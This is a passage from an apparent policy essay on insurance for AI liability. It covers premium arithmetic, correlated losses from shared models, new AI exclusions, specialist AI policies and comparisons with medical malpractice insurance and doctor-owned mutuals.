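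Liability insurers usually pay for the defence too, even if the claim is groundless. Cover also reassures customers, who routinely refuse uninsured suppliers, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But insurance can't remove every cost of a lawsuit, and Ross Intelligence closed despite having cover.

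### How an insurer sets a premium

Suppose 1,000 application builders each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year per firm, but each firm will lose either nothing or $10 million, and a $10 million loss would bankrupt most of them.

An insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about ten losses a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's loss makes another's no more likely, the total has a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) of:

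$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $31 million

Pooling 1,000 unpredictable risks makes the insurer's total annual payout fairly predictable. In roughly three years out of four, it would pay between $70 million and $130 million. It would pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500.

The premium must also cover salaries, brokers' commissions and profit. The share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims is its loss ratio. If that is 60%, each firm pays:

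$100,000 / 0.6 ≈ $167,000

A company as big as all 1,000 firms together would not need the insurer. It could pay its own losses, which would average $100 million a year, and save $67 million in premiums. Large firms therefore keep an advantage of $67,000 a year for each risk of this size, but this handicaps a small firm much less than a 1% chance of ruin would.

The calculation assumes that every firm is equally risky. If half of them have a 0.5% chance of the loss and half have a 1.5% chance, the average is still 1% and the premium is still $167,000. A careful firm with an expected loss of $50,000 would then pay more than three times that amount, and might decide not to buy insurance. If this effect, which economists call adverse selection, drove out all the careful firms, the insurer would have to charge the others $250,000.

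Insurers try to avoid it by checking how each client uses AI. The checks also reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. But much of the cost of a check is fixed, so it adds proportionally more to a small firm's premium. Many insurers have barely begun checking. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on their clients' use of AI.

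Small firms are also the least willing to pay for AI cover. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, published a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 70% of medium-sized and large firms would pay at least 10% more in premiums for cover against generative AI risks, compared with fewer than 40% of the smallest firms. The association thinks small firms are more sensitive to cost and see less risk. Their limited assets could be another reason, since a firm like the voice-cloning company would be buying cover largely for damages it could never pay itself.

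### When one model fails everywhere

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms build on the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs each firm $10 million. The expected total is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The standard deviation of the annual total rises from $31 million to about $995 million.

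To be sure of paying claims, the insurer would need $10 billion available at all times. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $500 million a year, or $500,000 per firm. The premium would rise from $167,000 to about $667,000, even though no firm had become more likely to suffer a loss.

Misuse can cause correlated losses like these. A criminal who finds a way around a popular model's safeguards may be able to use the same method on every product built on that model. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

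This problem especially affects application builders and deployers, since most of them rent models from a few suppliers. An insurer may charge them more, or refuse them, because its other customers use the same supplier. But many AI losses are independent. If a dental practice enters the wrong prices into its booking chatbot, no other practice is affected.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

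Until recently, most insurance for AI losses was silent cover, meaning the policy neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. A shop's general liability policy pays if a customer gets hurt, and older policies make no exception for injuries caused by software. Silent cover is useful to small firms because it costs them nothing extra, but they can't be sure it will pay. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer quoted in Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, says it is unclear whether an injury caused by AI belongs under a general liability policy or a cyber policy.

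More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report cited by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report found that insurers had left most of this exposure unpriced. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, produced it with co-authors who included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The estimate is plausible, since few policies mention agents at all, but AIUC benefits if businesses doubt their existing policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from a bigger insurance market.

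Insurers have started to remove silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies (Jones Day, 2026). According to aicentral, there are two main versions. The broader one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. The narrower one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury. Neither makes much difference to the pensioner's claim, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses.

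CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. These figures somewhat overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn, because an insurer doesn't have to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use the one it filed. But according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. Insurers usually add exclusions at renewal, and a small business without a lawyer to read the new wording could easily miss them.

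The broadest wording is the "absolute" exclusion. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, presented an example to the Lloyd's Market Association in April. The example excludes any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It also excludes claims over products that incorporate AI, and over a firm's failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI. Because of the word "alleged", a firm could lose its insurer's help with legal fees even if the claimant was wrong that AI was involved.

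*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, reports that absolute exclusions have so far appeared mainly in policies covering company directors, employment claims and the management of staff benefits. This matters to start-ups because their founders may face claims over their own conduct, as Character.AI's did. Fenwick finds cyber policies the most reliable source of cover for now. Some insurers are also narrowing technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies, which cover mistakes in a technology company's products and services. Application builders depend heavily on E&O cover, so they have more to lose from this narrowing than from the general liability exclusions.

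Fenwick advises policyholders to try to negotiate their own wording. A bank that pays millions in premiums can do this, but a firm with five employees will probably have to accept the standard form.

### Who can buy affirmative cover

Affirmative cover expressly names the AI losses it pays for. CFC (2026), a specialist insurer, announced in June that it was adding such cover to seven of its policies. Other companies sell separate AI policies, and at least two of these are designed for small businesses that use AI.

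HSB, an American insurer owned by the German company Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers claims arising from a business's own use of AI. HSB gives the examples of an AI-powered cleaning robot hitting a customer and a marketing image containing somebody else's copyrighted work. Businesses can buy the cover only through insurers that have partnered with HSB, subject to regulators' approval.

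Cowbell, a cyber insurer, launched a policy in November for small and medium-sized American businesses that let AI agents act for them. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy can pay for the firm's own losses and for claims by others, including defence costs. It covers agents that exceed their authority and agents that outsiders manipulate. In the earlier example of hidden instructions in fake invoices, an insured small business might recover its losses from Cowbell, but it would recover almost nothing from the model vendor, whose liability is capped.

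To price the policy, Cowbell looks at how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls exist. It can collect some of this information through connections to Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. If these connections work well, they could make it much cheaper to check small clients. Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, so buyers usually have no state guarantee fund to pay their claims if the insurer fails.

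AXA XL, a large commercial insurer, offers an extension to its cyber policy for businesses developing their own generative AI. Its announcement lists "potential misuse" among the risks these businesses should consider, but the *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect* covers only tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of regulations such as the EU's AI Act. The Geneva Association warns that the extension may not apply to firms that use somebody else's model, which would exclude most application builders.

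*Relm's NOVAAI Solution* describes a policy for AI developers that combines cyber and errors-and-omissions cover. Relm Insurance sells it to AI platforms and to companies that offer AI-based products, so an application builder could qualify. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, also accepts developers and application builders. Armilla says its customers range from growing AI companies to Fortune 1000 businesses, and that each policy includes an independent certification of the AI system.

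Armilla will cover up to $25 million per customer but no more than $5 million per model. A bank with five AI models could buy the full $25 million, while a start-up with one model could buy only $5 million. The per-model cap makes sense for the insurer because it limits the loss from any single flaw, but it gives less cover to companies that depend on one product.

### Insuring against a stranger's misuse

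The voice-cloning company needs a policy that pays when a criminal uses its tool. The table compares the cover that six insurers describe for a fraud in which the tool worked as designed.

| Policy | Main buyers | What must have happened | Would it pay for the fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Small firms that use AI | The firm's own use of AI caused injury, damage, libel or similar harm | No |
| Cowbell | Small firms that use AI agents | The firm's own AI erred, broke its limits or fell to manipulation | Probably not |
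| AXA XL | Firms building their own generative AI | Tampered training data, infringement or a regulatory breach | No |
| Armilla | Developers, application builders and deployers | The AI failed to perform as intended | Probably not |
| Relm Insurance | AI platforms and product companies | An error or failure in the AI product or service | Arguable |
| Testudo | Medium-sized and large deployers | A negligent act, error or omission involving generative AI | Arguable |

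Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance* gives Armilla's condition for cover, which is that the AI failed to perform as intended. A tool that clones a voice on request has performed as intended even if the customer is a fraudster. But if the company had added a consent check and the fraudster had beaten it, the company could argue that the check had failed. On that reading, a firm that takes some care is more likely to be able to claim than one that takes none.

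Relm's wording is broader, and a lawyer could argue that leaving out a consent check was an error in the product. However, Relm's three published claim scenarios concern copyright, discrimination and regulatory fines. Testudo's policy fits the pensioner's claim best because it covers other people's financial losses from negligent acts and omissions, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. But Testudo aims the policy at larger businesses that use generative AI, so a toolmaker with twelve employees may not qualify.

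In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied largely on insurers' public materials, which may differ from the contracts, and they warn that a more conservative reading would find substantially less affirmative cover.

Insurers do not pay for harm that a policyholder meant to cause. The toolmaker meant none, and the standard American general liability policy excludes injury or damage only if it was "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". Under wording like that, the fraudster's intent does not cancel the toolmaker's cover. But if the police had repeatedly told the toolmaker about frauds and it had done nothing, the insurer could argue that the toolmaker had expected more frauds and that the exclusion therefore applied.

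AXA XL also excludes grossly negligent acts, according to the Geneva Association. The more strongly the pensioner argues that the toolmaker ignored an obvious danger, the easier this exclusion makes it for the insurer to refuse to pay. If it refused, she would be left with a claim against a company that has little money.

Other exclusions depend on the kind of harm, regardless of who intended it. The Geneva Association expects that insurers may exclude "deepfake manipulation" while still covering negligence. A cloned voice is a deepfake, so the toolmaker would have no cover for the claim it is most likely to face, unless the exclusion applied only to the policyholder's own deepfakes. The absolute exclusion is clearer and worse for the toolmaker, because "any person" includes a fraudster.

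Firms can more easily insure against criminals who break into a system than against those who sign up as customers. Cyber insurers have covered break-ins for years, and Fenwick reports that some have confirmed they will cover attacks that use AI. The supplier in the hospital example, whose agent might be hijacked by criminals, therefore has better options than the voice-cloning company. A developer that lets anyone download its model has worse options because, according to the Geneva Association, insurers find it hard to verify the safety measures on open-source models, which other people can modify or misuse.

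A smaller developer can probably insure against a stranger's misuse only if an insurer agrees to cover it explicitly in the policy, which may be possible at a price. CSIS reports that AIUC writes policies of up to $50 million and that its customers include ElevenLabs, a company best known for voice cloning. But ElevenLabs is worth billions of dollars, so a firm of twelve people might not get the same terms.

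### What cover costs

HSB and Cowbell announced their policies without giving prices. Testudo's chief executive told the S&P Global journalist Hailey Ross (2026) that the company can quote within an hour, based on the customer's model supplier, how the customer uses the model and the customer's business more generally. Fast quotes would save small firms time, but they could still be high.

With a 60% loss ratio, the earlier formula puts the annual premium for a $5 million policy at roughly $83,000 if the chance of a full payout is 1%, and $8,300 if the chance is 0.1%. An application builder that spends $1 million a year might not be able to afford the higher premium, but the lower one would be less than 1% of its spending. Nobody has enough data to tell which of the two risks the firm presents, so insurers will charge for the uncertainty. The Geneva Association expects the resulting premiums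 to be prohibitive for some small and medium-sized businesses.

### Cover for the largest developers

Frontier developers can buy more insurance than other AI firms, but far less than they might need. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Specialist policies for other firms stop at $25 million to $50 million, but a start-up worth $2 million would have more insurance than assets if it bought even $5 million of cover. The shortage of insurance for very large losses therefore affects frontier developers most.

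AI firms can carry losses themselves instead of relying on outside insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and online liability risks. A captive, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition", sets money aside for future claims, can bring tax advantages, and can pass part of the risk to other insurers. But the money in it still comes from the owner, so it does not spread the loss over other firms.

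A small firm can't realistically do the same. To be sure of paying a $10 million loss from its own captive, it would have to put in $10 million, whereas a place in the pool of 1,000 firms would cost $167,000 a year. When the ordinary insurance market shrinks, companies with enough money to fund a captive can carry on much as before, while their smaller competitors have to choose between going uninsured and giving up customers who insist on cover.

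### Whether insurers can cover AI at all

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI and found that three posed a fundamental problem for traditional insurance: the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that clients know much more about their own AI than the insurer does. Of the other six, five posed some difficulty and one posed little.

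CSIS argues from this that AI "does not yet pass" the industry's own test, and that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. The Geneva Association, however, describes its ratings as subjective and a basis for discussion, and says that generative AI can be insured with new kinds of policy.

Some of CSIS's evidence is also weaker than it looks. To show that the average loss is unpredictable, it lists four losses as if false AI content had caused them all: C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud, a $110 million claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But Anthropic settled over pirated books, Arup was the victim of the fraud, and the $110 million is only what a claimant is asking for. CSIS also counts 90 exclusions in a table of 112 combinations of AI risks and insurance policies.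 Many of these are ordinary, such as an employment policy not covering a product recall, and a business needs only one of the eight policies to cover each risk.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about whether AI liability can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies that don't mention AI already cover some AI liability, and they expect cover that explicitly includes AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also recommend treating each kind of AI liability separately. This answers much of CSIS's argument about average losses, because an insurer can price injuries caused by cleaning robots without knowing what a copyright settlement costs.

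The policies that CFC, HSB and Cowbell introduced in 2026 support Abraham and Sharkey's argument. Correlated losses are a harder objection for Abraham and Sharkey to answer, because a flaw in a shared model could lead to many kinds of claim at once. Cyber insurance also took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. Even if AI insurance matures in half that time, that will be too late for a start-up that needs cover this year. Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about where the market will end up, and CSIS about how hard it is for some firms to buy cover now.

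Sellers of insurance produce much of the evidence on both sides. CSIS uses a count of American lawsuits over generative AI from Testudo, which sells cover against them. The count rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a low base. Kalinich's employer, Aon, arranged OpenAI's policy. HSB's finding that 91% of small and medium-sized businesses plan to use AI comes from its own survey. AIUC's links to the AI industry go beyond its co-authors. Fortune (2025) reports that one of its founders was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR, which tests frontier models. A post for LawAI, a legal research institute, discloses its author's work for AIUC. Sellers gain when businesses believe both that their old policies will not pay and that a new one will. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues both points and predicts that affirmative cover with limits in the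 billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry works together.

### How strict liability would change premiums

Liability law affects what insurance costs. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims may be unable to prove negligence, and they assume that companies will insure against the extra claims. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that many victims already have their own insurance. If an AI product injures someone whose health insurer pays the hospital, strict liability adds a second insurance policy for the same injury. The company passes its premium on to customers, who then pay for both policies.

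Liability insurance is also an expensive way to compensate people. At a 60% loss ratio, each $100 paid to victims costs $167 in premiums. American health insurers must generally spend at least 80% of premiums on care and improving its quality, so $100 of treatment costs their customers at most about $125. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the public worse off unless it prevents enough harm to justify the extra cost.

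His objection is strongest for physical injuries. It is weaker for fraud like the pensioner's, because she probably has no policy that would repay her $15,000, so a payment from the toolmaker's insurer would not duplicate other cover. The case against strict liability for fraud therefore needs another basis, such as doubt about whether insurers would sell the cover.

Suppose strict liability doubled the expected loss for each of the 1,000 application builders from $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The premium would rise from $167,000 to $333,000. A large company that paid its own losses would then save $133,000 on each such risk instead of $67,000, so small firms that buy insurance would fall further behind. Small firms that own little and stay uninsured would have less to fear from the change, so they would have even more reason not to buy insurance.

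## Medical malpractice insurance as a model

A surgeon who works alone can face a claim for several million dollars after a single operation. Few surgeons could pay it, but many doctors still run their own practices because an insurer takes on much of the risk for a yearly premium. Insurance could in principle do the same for an AI company with twelve employees, and liability would then do far less to protect large firms from smaller competitors.

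Small medical practices have survived alongside heavy liability. Studdert (2019) followed 480,894 American doctors who practised between 2008 and 2015, of whom 18% worked alone and another 26% in practices of two to ten. But malpractice insurance has become scarce or very expensive three times since 1970, and it depends on features of medicine that AI mostly lacks.

### How malpractice cover works

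Under a malpractice policy, the insurer agrees to investigate claims, provide a lawyer and pay damages up to a limit, according to GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit agency. The most common policy pays up to $1 million per incident and $3 million a year. Those limits are well above the average payment, which in 2001 was about $300,000 for a settlement and $500,000 for a trial verdict. But if a court awards $4 million, the insurer normally owes only $1 million. Victims' lawyers often settle for what the policy will pay instead of pursuing the doctor's house and savings, so insurance is only part of the reason doctors survive the largest claims financially.

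Doctors need their malpractice insurer to provide a legal defence even when a claim ends without any payment, as many do. In GAO's *Medical Malpractice Insurance* (2003), estimates from insurers and a trial lawyers' association of the share of claims that led to any payment ranged from 14% to 50%.

Policies differ in how they treat late claims. An *occurrence* policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the patient sues, while a *claims-made* policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year. Suppose a surgeon makes a mistake in 2026 and the patient sues in 2029. The 2026 insurer pays if the surgeon buys occurrence policies, and the 2029 insurer pays if she buys claims-made ones. A surgeon with claims-made policies who retired in 2028 therefore has no cover unless she bought an extra policy for late claims, known as tail cover.

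Late claims made the older kind of malpractice policy very hard to price, so most insurers now sell claims-made policies. The average malpractice claim takes more than five years to resolve. Employers of Wausau, an insurer, stopped selling malpractice cover in 1973 but had to set aside another $200 million for its old policies between 1982 and 1984, according to *Trends in Medical Malpractice Insurance, 1970-1985* (Posner, 1986).

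Insurers set a base price for each specialty in each area, then apply discounts or surcharges for factors such as a doctor's past claims. The table shows the yearly base prices for 2002 that GAO collected from one large insurer in Minnesota and one in Florida.

| Specialty | Minnesota | Palm Beach County, Florida | Dade County, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | $3,803 | $34,556 | $56,153 |
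| General surgery | $10,142 | $107,242 | $174,268 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | $17,431 | $123,924 | $201,376 |

A surgeon in Miami paid about 17 times as much for malpractice insurance as one in Minnesota. Most doctors can still afford their premiums. Bailey (2022), in *Is There a Correlation between Physician Employment and Liability Premiums?*, puts the average premium at about 3.2% of practice income, rising to 5% in high-risk specialties.

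Some states, including Colorado, Kansas and Wisconsin, require doctors to carry a minimum amount of cover, and most hospitals require it of doctors who treat patients there. These requirements keep careful doctors in the insurance pool, which reduces adverse selection. They also leave few doctors able to undercut their colleagues by going uninsured, as an AI company with too few assets to pay damages can do to its competitors.

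### Three crises

Between 1960 and 1972, the cost of the same level of cover rose sevenfold for physicians and tenfold for surgeons, according to a survey that Posner cites. In the mid-1970s, premiums rose by as much as 500% in some states, and the major commercial insurers stopped offering cover in others.

Doctors responded by founding their own insurers. Medical societies and other doctors' groups sponsored nearly 40 between 1975 and 1982, many of them mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders. GAO found that these companies had several advantages. They had no shareholders to pay, they knew the local doctors and courts, and some defended claims more aggressively than commercial insurers did. Because they were new, they also had no old claims to pay and could build up reserves from premiums for several years before many large claims came due. Even so, doctors often had to contribute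 capital on top of their premiums. By 2003, insurers owned or run by doctors covered about 60% of American doctors in private practice.

Forty-three states also authorised joint underwriting associations, which sell policies to doctors whom ordinary insurers turn away. All insurers selling property and casualty cover in the state must usually join, and they share any losses. At least eleven states set up patient compensation funds, which pay the part of an award above a threshold, often $100,000 at first. The funds collect a surcharge on doctors' and hospitals' ordinary premiums.

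Both schemes made cover easier to find, but politics kept their prices too low. Posner reports that some associations undercut commercial insurers and may have driven them out, making the shortage worse. Florida's compensation fund collapsed and then fought its member hospitals and doctors in court over more than $100 million it needed for past losses. Hardly any of the associations or funds tried to identify dangerous doctors or prevent injuries.

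Large hospitals could also cover their own malpractice losses. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science and medicine, between 750 and 1,000 hospitals were doing so by 1980. This suited the hospitals, but Posner thinks it left less money in the system for spreading risk. Something similar could happen in AI if the richest developers use captives (insurers they own) and leave smaller firms to insure one another.

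Prices jumped again in the mid-1980s. On Long Island, an obstetrician's premium was $68,100 for the year from July 1984 and provisionally more than $100,000 for the next. Nurse-midwives, who earned about $25,000 a year on average, were in a worse position. In 1985 they either had to pay $15,000 to $30,000 for cover or could not get it. A baby injured at birth may need care for life whoever delivers it, so a midwife's low income did not reduce the possible damages.

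Low-risk doctors were reluctant to pay more to subsidise riskier ones, and insurers competed for low-risk doctors' business with lower prices. High-risk specialists had once paid five to seven times as much as the lowest-risk doctors. By the mid-1980s they often paid ten to fourteen times as much.

In the third crisis, the St. Paul Companies, the country's second-largest malpractice insurer, stopped selling that insurance in 2002. Around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, the largest insurer raised its base price for obstetricians by 165% between 1999 and 2002. GAO concluded that rising losses on claims were the main cause of price increases in the long run, but insurers had also kept prices too low in the 1990s, when their investments were doing well. It calculated that the later fall in investment returns accounted for a price increase of only about 7%. Bailey cites a study of Illinois in which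 claims matter less, since only the first of the state's three most recent crises coincided with a big rise in payouts.

Whatever the cause, doctors' premiums rose even though they had not become more careless. Insurers' losses fell considerably after about 2004, but premiums fell much less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice Insurance*. An AI start-up facing a similar rise with six months of cash could not wait for premiums to fall.

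### Whether premiums pushed doctors into larger practices

American medicine has consolidated a great deal since then. The share of doctors in private practice fell by 18 percentage points between 2012 and 2024, to 42.2%, according to an American Medical Association survey reported in Healthcare Innovation's *AMA* (2025). The share working in hospital-owned practices rose from 23.4% to 34.5% over the same period, according to the AMA's *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before*.

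Premiums could have contributed to doctors leaving private practice, because hospitals usually provide cover for the doctors they employ. But the timing suggests that premiums were not the main cause, since doctors were leaving during one of the most stable periods the insurance market has had. Bailey reports that in seven of the ten years to 2020, more than 60% of the premiums in an annual survey did not change from the year before. Bailey says the move to employment may even have helped keep premiums steady.

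There are plenty of other explanations. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors $36.69 per unit of work in 1998 and $34.89 in 2021. Keeping up with inflation would have required $59.68. Doctors also complain about record-keeping rules and negotiations with health insurers, and younger ones increasingly prefer a salary. The AMA's *More physicians move to practices owned by hospitals & private equity groups* reports that, when doctors were asked why they had sold their practices, 70.8% rated the need for better payment rates as important, 64.9% access to costly resources and 63.6% help with payers' paperwork.

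However, that survey cannot rule out premiums as a reason for selling, because the six possible reasons in the chart in the AMA's *Reasons that private practices were sold* do not include malpractice insurance. In a 2021 survey by the American College of Surgeons, surgeons named the cost of malpractice insurance as a barrier to entering private practice.

Economists have mostly studied whether liability makes doctors work less or leave, not whether it makes them join larger practices. *The Effect of Malpractice Liability on the Delivery of Health Care* found no apparent effect on the total number of doctors, though higher costs may have discouraged some from starting, led others to leave sooner and reduced the number in rural areas. *The Impact of Liability on the Physician Labor Market* found that a 10% rise in expected liability costs was associated with a 2.9% fall in hours worked. The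 fall was about 12% among doctors aged 55 or older, perhaps because they could more easily afford to retire.

Some areas had serious problems that these averages don't show. In a rural part of Mississippi, family doctors stopped delivering babies to avoid a premium increase of more than 65%, the local hospital closed its maternity unit, and women had to travel about 65 miles to give birth. GAO confirmed several cases like this, but it also found that many of the departures reported by doctors' groups were exaggerated or had other causes. For example, five Florida hospitals had closed maternity units, but all five told GAO that demand had been low and other units were nearby.

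Doctors who stay in business can often pass on the cost of malpractice insurance. *Who Pays?* (2007), which used a large sample of group practices from 1994, 1998 and 2002, found that higher premiums did not reduce doctors' net incomes, because the practices raised their prices and did more work. But it studied only groups, and a doctor working alone may be less able to do either. An AI start-up may be even less able to, because doctors in one area tend to face the same increases and can all raise their prices together, whereas a start-up may be competing with a company rich enough to pay its own losses.

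Overall, insurance has kept small practices in business, and there is little evidence that premiums were a major reason doctors moved into hospital employment. The practitioners who suffered were mostly those who could do a lot of harm relative to what they earned, such as nurse-midwives and family doctors who delivered a few babies a year. Many small AI firms could also do a lot of harm relative to what they earn.

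### How AI differs from medicine

Malpractice insurers can look up past claims. American law requires anyone who makes a malpractice payment on a doctor's behalf to report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal database. From these reports, Studdert counted 68,956 paid claims between 2003 and 2015 against the doctors in his study, with an average payment of $355,631. That is roughly one paid claim a year for every 90 doctors, or about $4,000 per doctor per year before legal costs. The database also helps identify the riskiest doctors, since 2% of those in the study accounted for 39% of the claims.

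AI insurers have no claims history comparable to that of malpractice insurers. Courts have decided very few cases on misuse, and settlements are often confidential. Any history insurers did build up would also go out of date quickly. If an AI claim took five years to resolve, as malpractice claims do, the model involved would probably have left the market long before the insurer learned what the claim cost. Claims-made policies would help, because the insurer could raise its prices as soon as claims began to arrive, but prices in the first few years would still be guesswork.

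A doctor must have a licence, which a state board can take away. If a patient sues, the court asks what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done, and other doctors testify on that question. An insurer can therefore predict fairly well which claims its clients will lose. Nobody needs a licence to release a voice-cloning tool, and toolmakers have no settled practice on consent checks. A jury might decide in 2030 that leaving out a consent check in 2026 was careless, and the insurer would have to pay a claim based on a standard that did not exist when it set the premium.

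The possible losses are much larger, too. A doctor usually harms one patient at a time, so a limit of $1 million per incident can cover much of the loss. If fraudsters used the toolmaker's software to steal $150 million from 10,000 people, a policy with the usual yearly limit of $3 million would cover 2% of it. The losses would also occur together, and a flaw in a shared model could affect many insured firms at once.

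The last difference is that a doctor insures against her own negligence, while the toolmaker would need cover for a stranger's crime. But the two risks are more alike than they seem, because a court would hold the toolmaker liable only for its own carelessness in making the crime easy. Therapists face a similar risk and can still buy insurance. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to hurt someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person.

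A therapist knows her patients, whereas a toolmaker may have thousands of customers it has never spoken to. Criminals also look for the easiest target. If every other voice-cloning company introduced a consent check, fraudsters would move to the one that had not, and its risk would rise even though its product had not changed, whereas an obstetrician's risk does not rise when a nearby clinic becomes more careful. An insurer would need to track the whole market to price one toolmaker's policy, and its premium could be far too low within months.

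### Insurance for AI legal advice

Some application builders resemble doctors more closely. Amir and colleagues propose insurance for companies that sell automated legal advice. A user who lost money because of an error would claim directly from the insurer, without suing. For instance, if a mistake caused a court to dismiss a $5,000 small claim, the user could receive the full $5,000, and the company would pay $1,000 of that as a deductible.

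The insurer would set a maximum error rate for each kind of work, such as drafting documents or legal research. It would check the software through automated audits, random samples and users' complaints, and charge more if the results were poor. Cover would start with errors that are easy to recognise and value, such as missed filing deadlines or claims sent to the wrong court. Once insurers had some experience, they could extend cover to harder matters like legal strategy.

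Insuring an AI company against wrong answers about legal deadlines has much of what makes malpractice insurance work. Lawyers already buy similar cover, so insurers have decades of experience with missed deadlines. A deadline is either right or wrong, which largely settles the standard of care. The value of the user's case limits each loss, and the mistake is the company's own. Amir and colleagues also argue that insurance would cost less than having a lawyer review every answer, and that such review would cancel most of the savings from using AI.

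A user whose case was dismissed might have lost it anyway, and a client who sues a human lawyer usually has to prove that she would have won. If the insurer paid without checking this, it would settle claims faster, but premiums would have to cover many claims over cases that the user would have lost anyway. In many American states, only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, so a company whose AI gives such advice could be breaking the law even if it is fully insured.

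Software also repeats its mistakes. In the earlier example, a start-up gave 1,000 users the wrong deadline and cost them $10 million. Under the usual limits for doctors, the insurer would pay $3 million if it counted each user's loss separately, and only $1 million if it treated the wrong deadline as a single incident.

The analogy therefore works best for application builders whose main risk is a mistake that harms their own customers, in a field where professionals already have insurance. Software that helps with tax returns or building surveys might qualify. The analogy works less well for the voice-cloning company, even though it also builds applications. It is weakest for model developers, whose customers may use the same model for legal advice, medical notes and computer games, so an insurer can't easily assign the model to a specialty as it would a doctor.

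### What a developers' mutual would need

If commercial insurers will not cover small AI firms at a reasonable price, the firms could start a mutual, as doctors did. It would first need enough members. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. That probability is close to the rate of paid claims among doctors in Studdert's study, but the amount is nearly three times the average payment. Suppose also that claims are independent, and that the mutual aims to hold enough money to pay all of them in at least 199 years out of 200.

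| Members | Average claims per year | Claims it must be able to pay | Money needed per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 3 | $60,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | $19,000 |

Each member's claims cost $10,000 a year on average, whatever the size of the mutual. A mutual with 50 members needs to hold $60,000 per member, while one with 1,000 members needs less than $20,000 per member. There are probably enough application builders to reach 1,000 members, but not enough developers that train large models.

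A small mutual can make up for its size by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In the 1980s doctor-owned companies typically kept the first $200,000 to $500,000 of each loss and passed the rest to a reinsurer, according to Posner. If an AI mutual with 50 members kept the first $250,000 of each claim, three claims would cost it $750,000, or $15,000 per member instead of $60,000. The reinsurer would have to charge more than $7,500 a year per member, since it would expect to pay 1% of the remaining $750,000 of a claim for each.

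This arithmetic would not hold for a flaw in a shared model, because a reinsurer would probably refuse that risk or limit what it paid for any single flaw. If every firm in a mutual of 1,000 faced a $1 million claim and the reinsurer's limit was $50 million, it would pay $50,000 per member. The mutual could reduce the problem by restricting how many members built on the same model, but it would then have to turn away firms that used the most popular models.

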